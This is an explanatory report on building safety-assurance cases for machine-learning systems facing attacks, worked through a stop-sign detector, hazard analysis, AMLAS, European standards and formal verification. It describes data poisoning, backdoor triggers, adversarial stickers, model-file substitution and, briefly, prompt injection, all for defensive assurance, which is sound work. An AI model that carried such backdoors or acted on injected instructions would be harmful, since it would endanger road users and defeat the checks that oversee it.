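# Safety-Assurance Evidence for Machine-Learning Systems Under Security Attack

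## Safety claims, security threats and assurance cases

A machine-learning (ML) system is a computer system whose behaviour comes largely from data. To make one recognise stop signs, for example, engineers train a model on many labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a stop sign looks like. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels. Such a system can cause harm if it fails by chance, as when low sun washes out a picture, or if somebody makes it fail. A developer who wants to use one where lives depend on it has to give regulators and customers good reason to believe that the remaining risk, including the risk from attacks, is acceptable. Safety-assurance evidence is the material that supports this belief, such as hazard analyses, mathematical proofs, test results, records of where the data and the model came from, and logs from operation. An assurance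 case is the structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about the system. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

One example is a road vehicle that must stop at stop signs. A camera films the road, and an ML detector marks any stop sign in each frame. When the detector reports one, the planner, which is the software that sets the vehicle's speed, brakes. An attacker could put stickers on a sign, alter some of the detector's training images, or tamper with the camera feed.

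### Safety and security

Engineers often separate safety from security by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. This distinction is awkward for the stop-sign vehicle, since a pedestrian is hurt just as badly whether the sun or a sticker hid the sign. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), a critique of how AI developers use the word "safety", uses more detailed definitions. It follows the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 in defining safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. The paper defines security, in a form common in computing, as the enforcement of a policy that sorts a system's states into authorised and unauthorised ones.

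Safety in this sense is a property of the whole vehicle on its road, including its brakes, its passengers and the traffic around it, so evidence about the detector alone cannot establish it. Singhal also argues that safety work can stop, at least for a time, once the remaining risk is tolerable, while security work against an adversary who adapts cannot. Unlike rain, attackers change in response to an engineer's remedy.

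Any safety case still has to address security, because a measure that works well against chance faults can be useless against an attack. *Security-informed safety*, guidance from the British government's protective security authority (NPSA), uses the slogan "If it's not secure, it's not safe." The checksum is an example. It is one of the main methods that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists for detecting errors in safety-related data. The sender computes a short number from the data and sends it along, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. A random transmission fault will almost always produce a mismatch. But the computation uses no secret, so someone who deliberately alters the data can also compute the matching number.

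Redundancy has a similar weakness. If two detectors each miss one sign in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same sign once in a million. A sticker that fools both detectors makes their misses dependent, so that figure no longer holds. Such stickers are a realistic worry because an attack built against one model can work on another, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the current taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards institute.

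An attacker can turn a safety measure into a hazard. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher (2020), in Part 2 of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, analysed a golf cart that researchers had converted into a self-driving taxi. When its cruise control failed, the cart made an emergency stop, which is a sensible response to a broken part. But an attacker could use falsified data to trigger the brake at a dangerous moment, such as when the cart is in the middle of a junction.

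### Where an attacker can reach the system

A threat model states an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the model, including its parameters, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than submit inputs and see the outputs. Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher assumed expert attackers for their golf cart because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise attacking it.

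The earliest point of attack is the training data. Poisoning means tampering with training data or a model so that the trained system misbehaves. Crude poisoning degrades the model on all inputs, and ordinary performance measurements usually expose it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. According to Vassilev and colleagues, Gu and colleagues built the first backdoor made by poisoning in 2017. Gu's team added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class of their choice, and the classifier learned to give that class to any picture with the patch. For example, the patch might be a yellow square on a stop sign and the class "speed limit". Poisoning does not require a break-in, because some public datasets are lists of web addresses,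 and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace the pictures.

Many developers also start from a model that somebody else has pre-trained on general data, and adapt it to their own task. A backdoor in the supplied model can survive the adaptation. Anyone who can write to the model file, which holds the finished parameters, or to the code and libraries that produce it, can also plant a backdoor directly. If this happens after testing, the test results are for a different model from the one in the car.

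Once the vehicle is on the road, its sensors and inputs are exposed to attack. An evasion attack changes a system's input during use so that the system gives a wrong output, and an adversarial example is an input crafted for such an attack. The attacker exploits weaknesses that training left in the model, without planting anything there. Eykholt and colleagues, whose work the NIST taxonomy covers, evaded a sign classifier in various physical environments by putting black and white stickers on road signs. A detector is harder to attack because it has to find the sign in the scene as well as name it. The attack must succeed in several candidate regions of the picture at once and keep working as distance, angle and light change. Researchers designed the ShapeShifter attack for detectors, but an attacker can also use the cruder method of smearing the lens.

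Systems built on language models have an additional weakness because they receive the developer's instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by inserting untrusted text that the model treats as an instruction. In the direct form, the user types the text. In the indirect form, a third party hides it in a web page or e-mail that the system later reads. Prompt injection matters a great deal for chatbots and for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, but it does not apply to a stop-sign detector, which takes no text instructions.

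Attackers can also target outputs. According to Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, false data sent to the golf cart's planner could drive the vehicle into obstacles that its laser sensors had correctly detected. This is ordinary computer intrusion, and Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A safety case for the vehicle must still cover them.

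Finally, an update brings in new data, a new model file or new software, which reopens every earlier opportunity for tampering. Some systems also retrain on data they collect in operation. Attack detectors in industrial plants do this to keep up with slow changes in the machinery. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during collection, so that the retrained detector later misses a real attack.

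### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and car makers, hospitals and others have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case is usually defined as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that shows soundly and understandably that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A case for a taxi on private grounds therefore does not carry over to city streets.

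Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, describe the three building blocks of an assurance case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false and needs support. Evidence is the factual basis, such as a design document or a test result. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Their notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), shows these as a tree with the top claim at the root. The other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), has much the same structure but uses the terms "goal", "strategy" and "solution" for claim, argument and evidence.

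A top claim like "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute directly, as Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) note in Part 1 of *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*. The writer of the case makes it precise and then splits it into subclaims until evidence bears on each one. For the stop-sign vehicle, the top claim might read:

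*On the roads for which it has approval, the vehicle stops at stop signs reliably enough that the remaining risk of harm is tolerable, even when an attacker within the stated threat model tries to prevent it.*

Three subclaims answer the three attacks:

1. The detector recognises a stop sign despite any stickers that leave the sign plain to a human driver.
2. Nobody has tampered with the training data or the model in a way that makes the detector miss stop signs.
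3. The detector works on a true and current picture of the road, or else the vehicle notices the tampering and moves to a safe state.

The first subclaim is deliberately limited because an attacker can cover the sign, as Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues observe, and a camera cannot read a covered sign. Either the threat model excludes that case or the designers handle it by other means, such as a map of known stop signs. The three subclaims alone do not establish the top claim. A full case also needs claims about the brakes, the planner, the internal network and bad weather. Engineers decide which claims a case needs using security-informed hazard analysis and AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for ML components.

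Here is one small fragment in full, invented for illustration. It supports part of subclaim 3.

- Claim: the detector processes only frames that the vehicle's own camera has just recorded.
- Argument: the camera attaches to each frame a counter and a code that it computes with a secret key, and the receiving computer discards any frame with a wrong code or an old counter. An attacker on the cable who lacks the key cannot produce a valid code.
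- Evidence: a log in which testers altered, replaced or replayed 10,000 frames on the cable and the computer discarded all of them.
- Side claim, which needs its own support: no attacker can obtain the key.

The log is a verification artefact, meaning a checkable product of verification work, and the case needs an argument linking it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case outline for advanced AI because it gives evidence for a claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. In the camera example, leaving out the argument would hide the claim's dependence on the key staying secret. The log covers only forgeries by people without the key, and 10,000 more frames would not change that. The fragment also covers only the cable, and a smeared lens yields genuine frames with valid codes. For lens tampering on the golf cart, Bloomfield,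 Bishop and Fletcher listed a cross-check against the laser sensors and recommended an automatic check of image quality.

There is less agreement on how to account for attackers in an assurance case that engineers wrote with accidents in mind. Little guidance existed on structuring a joint safety and security argument when the SCSC, a British engineers' club, published *Security Informed Safety* (2025). Bandur, Lawford and colleagues built a case for wireless software updates in cars that treated safety and security as equals, but came to doubt that design. In *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, they propose writing the safety case first and then checking whether malicious action would invalidate each claim and assumption.

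Bandur and colleagues use a takeaway coffee cup as their worked example. The safety case assumes that the cup contains no toxic material, and it requires dry storage, printed instructions and a weekly check. These measures are reasonable against accidents but would not stop a poisoner with a key to the storeroom. The first repair adds separate security claims about restricted access, vetted staff and tamper-proof packages. Bandur and colleagues dislike this result because it keeps safety and security apart, and nobody examines how they interact. They prefer to rewrite the claims so that each covers harm "by accident or malicious action". They also argue that protection against accidents is not enough, because a lid that survives every accidental knock may still fail after someone has quietly damaged its catch. The method depends on how openly the original case states its assumptions, and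 they do not offer it as a full security analysis.

### Why test accuracy cannot carry the claim

The most familiar evidence about an ML model is its accuracy on test data, pictures that the developer kept out of training. If the detector finds 99.9% of the stop signs in a large test set, that is useful evidence about chance failures, but it supports none of the three subclaims.

For stickers, the gap is easy to write down. Let $f$ be the detector, let $x$ be a picture of a stop sign from ordinary traffic, and let $S(x)$ be the perturbation set, which contains $x$ and every stickered version of it that the threat model allows. Test accuracy estimates

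$$A = \Pr_x[\,f(x) = \text{stop}\,],$$

while subclaim 1 is about

$$R = \Pr_x[\,f(x') = \text{stop for every } x' \in S(x)\,].$$

Since $S(x)$ contains $x$, $R$ cannot exceed $A$, but $A$ places no other limit on $R$. $A$ can be 0.999 while $R$ is zero if, for every sign, there is some sticker that fools the system. Testing on a million more clean pictures would only give a more precise estimate of $A$, whereas an attacker chooses $x'$ because the system fails on it. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to be less robust to attack.

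Test accuracy is even weaker evidence about backdoors. Attackers choose triggers that are rare in normal use so that the model performs normally and avoids suspicion, so a competently backdoored detector will also score 99.9%. Test accuracy also gives no evidence about the security of the camera feed, because test images are read from a disk and never pass through the vehicle's lens or cable.

Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues think that driving experience alone is unlikely to demonstrate safety, especially when security threats are considered. Even without attackers, the amount of random testing required is discouraging. Past attack rates are a poor guide to future risk, because a person who finds a working sticker pattern can publish it and expose every vehicle that uses the same model. A developer could fairly multiply the frequency of attacks by their success rate and add the product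 to the other risks only if attacks came at a steady rate.

Adding stickered signs to the test set helps somewhat, but it measures performance only against the stickers that the testers thought of. In a study that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, Apruzzese and colleagues examined real attacks on a commercial detector of phishing pages. They found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred the images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

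## Deciding what evidence is required: hazard analysis, templates and standards

A safety case contains evidence only for the claims its writers chose to make, so it can miss what nobody thought of. Before collecting evidence, the developer therefore needs a systematic way to list what is required. The developer can analyse the hazards of the particular vehicle or start from an argument template that other engineers have worked out, and must also meet the demands of the law and of the standards that customers and regulators recognise. Much of this material was developed with accidents in mind, and attackers are sometimes added late or left out.

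### Security-informed hazard analysis

Hazard analysis is the search for conditions that can lead to harm, such as a vehicle entering a junction without stopping, and for their causes. In 2018 the British standards body BSI published PAS 11281, a code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles and the systems around them. Its recommendations cover a manufacturer's security policy and culture, development process, maintenance of defences, incident handling and vehicle design. They are mostly about process and don't set a threshold that an ML model must meet.

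Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher, in *Impact of security on safety*, list four things that security can change in a risk assessment: the boundary of the system, the other systems that could affect safety, the people with a stake in the system, and the validity of the design assumptions. For example, a map server belongs inside the boundary if an attacker could use it to delete a stop sign from the vehicle's map, but engineers who think only of accidents may leave it out.

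The risk assessment associated with PAS 11281 has seven steps, which *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* sets out as follows:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and its assets, and agree which decisions the assessment will support.
2. Collect existing analyses, identify possible attackers and threat scenarios, and set the criteria for judging risk.
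3. Look for conflicts between safety requirements and security policies, resolve them and record the decisions.
4. Carry out a preliminary risk analysis of the architecture, covering hazards, causes, vulnerabilities, existing protections and the evidence still needed.
5. Turn the results into specific attack scenarios, concentrating on those with large consequences.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capabilities an attacker would need and the harm that could follow.
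7. Review the defences, the uncertainties and the assumed threat, and add protections where necessary.

Bloomfield and colleagues use a Hazop (hazard and operability study) for the fourth step. A team takes a diagram of the system and applies a set of guidewords, such as "no", "late" or "wrong value", to each data flow. It records what could cause each resulting deviation, what hazard could follow and what protection exists. The security-informed version adds security guidewords and has security experts work with the safety engineers, because safety engineers may not know how easily someone could exploit a weakness and security engineers may not know what the vehicle would do next.

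TIGARS, the self-driving golf cart project, tried the method. The team assumed an expert attacker and concentrated on three interfaces around ML components, including object detection and sensor fusion. It kept the standard guidewords for data flows and values, and added malicious acts to the possible causes. It found that an attacker who could alter the inputs or outputs of these components would pose a credible threat.

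One entry from the hazard log shows how the method leads to evidence. It applies the guideword "no action" to the camera feed data flow, meaning that no image arrives. The team recorded two causes, hardware failure and tampering with the lens, and one hazard, a spurious safety stop. It listed a cross-check against the laser sensor and checks before each test as existing protections, and recommended adding checks on image quality and on whether the camera feed is live.

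The second cause changes what the developer has to show. If the entry had mentioned only hardware failure, the camera's failure rate and a working check for a dead feed might have been enough. But a camera with a smeared lens still delivers frames, so that check would not detect the problem. The developer also needs results from testing the image-quality check on deliberately smeared lenses.

A protection listed in a hazard log is a claim that needs evidence. When the TIGARS engineers ran the cart on rollers in a small test room, its laser sensor sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or measured its distance poorly. The cart's distance estimates also fluctuated, so it sometimes judged a stationary object at a safe distance to be too close and issued a brake instruction. A single instruction committed the cart to a complete stop. The hazard in the log could therefore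 occur without an attacker, and an attacker would have needed only one false reading to cause it. The engineers proposed that the cart should brake only after several consecutive signals. That would make false stops harder to provoke, but it would also require evidence that the delay does not make real emergencies worse.

This study provides limited evidence for the method. The cart was a research vehicle for private grounds, and its builders followed no automotive standard and gave security only preliminary attention. The team applied only the fourth of the seven steps, so the study did not test how the method ranks attack scenarios. It also did not compare the results with those of an ordinary Hazop or another method, so it does not show how many additional attacks the extra effort uncovers. Bloomfield and colleagues expect production vehicles to be better protected and think industry will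 find PAS 11281 challenging.

The three interfaces were all in the running vehicle, and a team that looks only there will miss poisoned training images. The diagram for the stop-sign detector should therefore also show the pictures and labels that go into training, any pre-trained model that is brought in, and how the finished model file reaches the car. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the analysis periodically and whenever a safety-related component changes or new threat information appears.

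### Argument templates

A template gives the developer a ready-made argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. One example is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out its six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the last stage and works through the example of a stop-sign detector.

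Each stage produces artefacts, which may be documents, datasets, test results or the model itself. The developer uses these artefacts to fill in part of a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation. The last column of this table is not part of AMLAS, which has no stage devoted to attacks.

| AMLAS stage | Main artefacts | Where an attacker could matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the ML component; safety requirements for the component | Attacks missing from the vehicle's hazard analysis |
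| 2. Requirements | Measurable ML requirements; results of checking that they are the right ones | Stickers missing from the conditions the detector must withstand |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; log of how the team made the data; validation results | Poisoned images or labels |
| 4. Training | The model; development log; internal test results | Backdoors in a pre-trained model or tampering with the training code |
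| 5. Verification | Test or proof results; justification of the verification data | Evasion attacks that the verification data do not represent |
| 6. Deployment | Log of assumptions; check of the hardware and software platform; integration test plan and results | Replaced model files, tampered sensors and compromised updates |

AMLAS can leave out attacks from its first stage because Hawkins and colleagues limit it to the ML component and take the safety requirements of the whole system as an input. The first argument pattern includes an explicit assumption that the system safety process has identified the right requirements for the component. If that process covered only accidents, the developer can complete all six stages without considering an attacker.

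In their worked example, Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find any stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. They set the requirement per frame because the vehicle gets many chances to see each sign. At 50 km/h, the vehicle covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 170 frames. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of ten misses in a row during the approach would be below one in ten billion.

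A sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach, so misses in different frames are no longer independent. Suppose a test vehicle records the same number of frames at each of twenty signs. If it detects nineteen signs in every frame and misses a stickered one in every frame, it still scores 95% overall. A stricter reading of the requirement can apply it to each sign separately, but then the developer has to report results for each sign instead of pooling the frames.

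In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues translate their requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well it locates the signs. The detector must reach it across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, with up to half of the sign obscured, and with damage to the sign. Obscuration and damage most resemble stickers, but a detector that works with a branch across half the sign may still fail on a much smaller pattern designed to deceive it. A developer could add stickers to these conditions, but would also have to replace the average score with a requirement on the detector's performance against the worst sticker that the threat model allows.

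The data requirements in the third stage concern relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. In the example, the pictures come from Germany, so the team has to remove signs that do not appear on British roads. It also adds artificial images because too few of the pictures show heavy rain. It trains the people who label the pictures and checks a random sample of their work. These are checks for honest mistakes. If an attacker had altered 50 of 100,000 pictures and the team checked 1,000 at random, it would have about a 39% chance of looking at at least one altered picture, and might not notice anything wrong with it.

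Paterson and colleagues suggest starting the fourth stage from a network already used in an autonomous truck, to save computation. Their reason is that the driving scenes are similar. A backdoor in the truck's network can survive this adaptation, so the development log should also record who trained that network, what data they used, and who could have changed it since.

The last two stages, verification and deployment, come closer to security. Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be independent of development and gathered with an "adversarial mindset". Their examples are difficult natural conditions, such as fog with low light and a partly hidden sign. For deployment, they expect engineers to compress the model to fit the vehicle's computer and to repeat the verification on that hardware. Repeating it would detect accuracy lost in compression, but it would probably not detect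 that someone had substituted a backdoored model, because that model would behave normally on the same tests.

A developer can still use AMLAS in a case about attacks, since every stage has a natural place for the missing evidence, but the developer has to supply the threat model. Researchers have applied AMLAS to pedestrian emergency braking, sepsis treatment and wildfire alerts, which suggests that its structure adapts well.

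The consultancy Adelard wrote a broader set of templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, with an autonomous transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021). The templates divide the top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, into claims that the safety requirements capture all the necessary behaviour, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. Individual templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, an ML-based sensor and changes to the system over time.

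The templates include suggested evidence. To show that requirements are well defined, a developer might supply the minutes of a review by qualified people, including experts in testing ML. To show that they are complete, the developer could supply a hazard analysis and a matrix linking each known hazard to a requirement. A risk assessment, simulations and experience with similar systems can support the claim that the requirements would reduce the risk enough. The templates also list defeaters, which are reasons for doubting a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

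Attackers have only a small part in these arguments. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vehicle to be reasonably resilient to hostile people in its area, but say that a specific scenario may need additional threat analysis. They list security among the things to examine when reviewing training data. They also point out that trust in evidence depends partly on security, since a test log that anyone can edit supports very little. But they treat security as a separate property, which would need its own lower-level claims. The developer still has to write those claims and examine how safety and security interact, as Bandur and colleagues argued about parallel safety and security cases.

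### Standards and legal duties

A standard or law can require a result, such as resistance to a stated attack; a process, such as a threat analysis; or a document, such as a record of the training data. The difference matters because a company can follow the required process and write every required document, yet its detector can still fail when someone puts a sticker on a sign.

The European Union's AI Act requires a result, but only in general terms. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks through poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, as well as confidentiality attacks and model flaws. These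 measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, but the Article does not set a success rate or specify how strong an attacker the system must withstand.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the new dates in Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for the standalone uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products under Annex I.

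Article 15 does not itself bind the maker of the stop-sign vehicle, because European type-approval law for cars is in Section B of Annex I, to which the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it makes rules on AI safety components under type-approval law. Car makers already have a separate security duty under UN Regulation No. 155. They need an approved cybersecurity management system, must assess the risks to each vehicle type, and must test their security measures before approval. This evidence covers both process and test results, though the regulation is not specific to ML.

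The draft standard meant to support Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The European standards bodies issued it for comment in May 2026, and the German standards body's entry for the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), says the public enquiry ends on 15 July 2026. The draft can still change and is not yet a European Standard. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a finished standard of this kind, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

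The draft covers processes, results and documents. Its early clauses cover how to identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks. A long clause then describes measures for data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with headings for each on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. The final clause covers documentation, including records of threats, measures and tests.

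The testing clause matters most for a safety case. It has separate subclauses on resistance to poisoning, on adversarial testing, and on composite and red-team testing. A red team is a group that plays the attacker, often against a complete system. The adversarial testing subclause covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. Stating these assumptions should prevent the common overstatement of testing with attackers who can only submit inputs and then claiming resistance to attackers who have the model's parameters. Other subclauses cover the events in a system's life that call for new tests, and acceptance criteria. Fixing these criteria before testing prevents developers from choosing the pass mark to suit the results.

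Conformity with the draft would not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. CEN-CENELEC allows a provider to use alternative measures when a technique is not reasonably attainable, if the technical documentation justifies them. The draft also leaves conventional computer security to other standards, so forged messages on the vehicle's internal network could fall outside it. Its definition of an adversarial example requires a "small perturbation", which fits faint noise in an image better than a conspicuous sticker. Its separate definition of model evasion has no such limit and would include the sticker.

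EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a finished European standard. ETSI, which sets European telecommunications standards, adopted it on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw conflicting standards. Its thirteen principles are arranged from secure design to the disposal of data and models. The topics they cover include threat evaluation, the supply chain, documentation of data and models, appropriate testing, and monitoring of the system's behaviour.

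EN 304 223 mainly contributes process evidence and records to a safety case. A documented supply chain would help support the claim that nobody tampered with the detector, and the testing principle gives a reason to run attack tests. But the standard is a baseline for AI systems in general, so it cannot define what a stop-sign detector must withstand on the road. A companion specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on assessing conformity. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the specification was still in development.

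Car makers also have their own standards. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes an assurance argument for the AI system. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, covers vehicle cybersecurity engineering generally. It calls for a cybersecurity case and for a threat analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers identify what needs protection, work out possible attack paths, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. A manufacturer that uses both standards has to connect the safety argument for the AI with the security argument for the vehicle. For instance, the threat analysis should include stickers on signs, even though this attack requires no access to the vehicle's electronics.

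ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals with functional safety, which concerns whether a safety function will still work when hardware or software fails. It is mainly relevant to the development process, and a developer who uses it still needs a separate threat model. ISO/IEC 26160 is a project connected with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computing products. Under the scheme, a manufacturer states the security properties it claims for a product and the threats it has considered, and an independent laboratory evaluates the product. The laboratory's result is stronger evidence than the manufacturer's own record, but it covers only the stated properties and threats. A certificate for the camera's encryption, for example, would not support a claim about stickers.

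### From one hazard to a list of evidence

The hazard analysis for the stop-sign vehicle can begin with the data flow from the detector to the planner. Applying the guideword "no" to this flow gives a deviation in which the planner receives no report of a stop sign that is present. The hazard is that the vehicle enters the junction without stopping. Fog, low sun and a dirty lens are accidental causes. To find malicious causes, the team works backwards through the camera, the model and the training data, and also considers the message to the planner.

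The table below illustrates the result. A real team would add the accidental causes and more attacks. Subclaims 1 to 3 concern stickers, tampering with the data or model, and a true picture of the road. The last two rows give further claims from the analysis.

| Threat | Subclaim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts stickers on the sign | 1. The detector recognises the sign despite any sticker in the perturbation set | A definition of the allowed stickers; proofs or statistical bounds where they can cover that set; results of adaptive attacks, including printed stickers on real signs |
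| Someone alters training images or labels | 2. Nobody has tampered with the data in a way that makes the detector miss signs | Records of where the images came from and who could change them; results of searches for poisoned images and backdoors |
| A supplier's pre-trained model contains a backdoor | 2. Nobody has tampered with the model in that way | The supplier's training records; backdoor tests on the adapted model |
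| Someone replaces the model file after testing | 2. The model in the car is the one that the testers examined | A signed record identifying the tested file; a log showing that the car rejects altered files |
| Someone replays old frames on the camera cable | 3. The detector receives current, genuine frames, or the vehicle notices | Results of forgery and replay tests; evidence that the secret key is safe |
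| Someone smears the lens | 3. The picture is good enough, or the vehicle notices | Tests of the image-quality check with smeared lenses; its rate of false alarms |
| Someone deletes the detector's message to the planner | The planner receives every sign report, or notices a loss | Attack tests on the internal network; tests of the planner's response to missing messages |
| Someone triggers the vehicle's safety stop on purpose | An attacker cannot use the safe state to create another serious hazard | Analysis and tests of forced stops, including stops in a junction |

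The table includes the safety stop because protections in the rows above it, such as the image-quality check, can trigger it. An attacker could exploit that, as with the golf cart. A team that worked through each threat separately could easily miss this risk.

The table does not yet show how good each result has to be. For accidental causes, a developer can start from the tolerable rate of missed stops and divide it among the causes. This method works less well for stickers because the rate of attacks is unsteady. Suppose the developer can tolerate one missed stop from stickers in ten million encounters with signs, and one sign in 100,000 carries a hostile sticker. The detector could then fail on one stickered sign in a hundred. But if hostile stickers become a hundred times as common, the vehicle will miss a hundred times as many stops as the developer allowed.

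A pass mark based on the attacker's effort is less sensitive to such a change. The developer might require that a skilled team, given full knowledge of the model and a stated amount of time and equipment, fails to find any sticker in the perturbation set that makes the vehicle miss a stop. Engineers already rate the feasibility of attacks using factors like these under ISO/SAE 21434. Somebody must still judge how much effort a real attacker would spend, and a stronger method may appear the following year. But this pass mark gives the testers a definite task and lets a reviewer see which attackers the evidence covers.

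## Formal verification: proofs about a network and their limits

A skilled team can search for months and still miss a hostile sticker. Formal verification is meant to remove this doubt. A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a network has a given property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has thought to test. A correct proof rules out every attack within that set, but attacks that use inputs outside it remain possible.

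### The robustness problem

It is easiest to start with a classifier, which receives a picture of one road sign, gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. Let $x_0$ be a picture of a stop sign and $S(x_0)$ the perturbation set around it. Let $f(x)$ now stand for the score margin of a picture $x$, which is the score for "stop" minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier answers "stop" when the margin is positive, so the developer wants to prove that

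$$f(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in S(x_0).$$

In most research, $S(x_0)$ contains every picture whose pixel values each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most some small number $\varepsilon$. Such a set is too large to test exhaustively. A colour picture of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 values. Even if each value could take only three settings, the set would contain more than $10^{1288}$ pictures.

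A verifier can report that a property is true, false or unknown. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions, under which a verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either quality is of little use alone, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a program that searches for adversarial examples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete. A safety case needs soundness first, because an unsound verifier can certify a dangerous network, while an incomplete one only leaves some true properties unproved.

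The property concerns one starting picture, so to learn about stop signs in general, a developer runs the verifier on many test pictures and counts the proofs. The share with a proof is a cautious estimate of $R$, the share of signs that the system recognises under every allowed change. The test pictures are a sample, so the developer also needs statistics to generalise from them.

### How a verifier reaches an answer

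A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to verify by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad f = h_2 - 2h_1.$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. At the starting input $(1, 1)$, $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1, so the margin is 1.

The simplest method uses interval bounds. The verifier works through the network layer by layer and computes the smallest and largest value that each neuron could take. If each input can change by up to 0.1, both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Then $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 0.2. Similarly, $h_2$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin is therefore at least $0.8 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, which proves the property.

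With changes of up to 0.2, the same arithmetic gives $0.6 - 2 \times 0.4 = -0.2$. This neither proves nor refutes the property, because the method combines the smallest $h_2$ with the largest $h_1$, and no input produces both. $h_2$ falls to 0.6 only when both inputs are 0.8, and $h_1$ is then 0.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this loss by recording how each neuron depends on the inputs. It replaces the bent ReLU function with straight lines above and below it. In the example, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is never less than 0.6, so $h_2$ simply equals it. For $h_1$, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ runs from −0.4 to 0.4, and the straight line $0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.2$ is never below the ReLU in that range. If the verifier puts this upper bound in place of $h_1$, it gets

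$$f \ge (x_1 + x_2 - 1) - 2\,[\,0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 0.2\,] = 2x_2 - 1.4.$$

Since $x_2$ is at least 0.8, the margin is at least 0.2.

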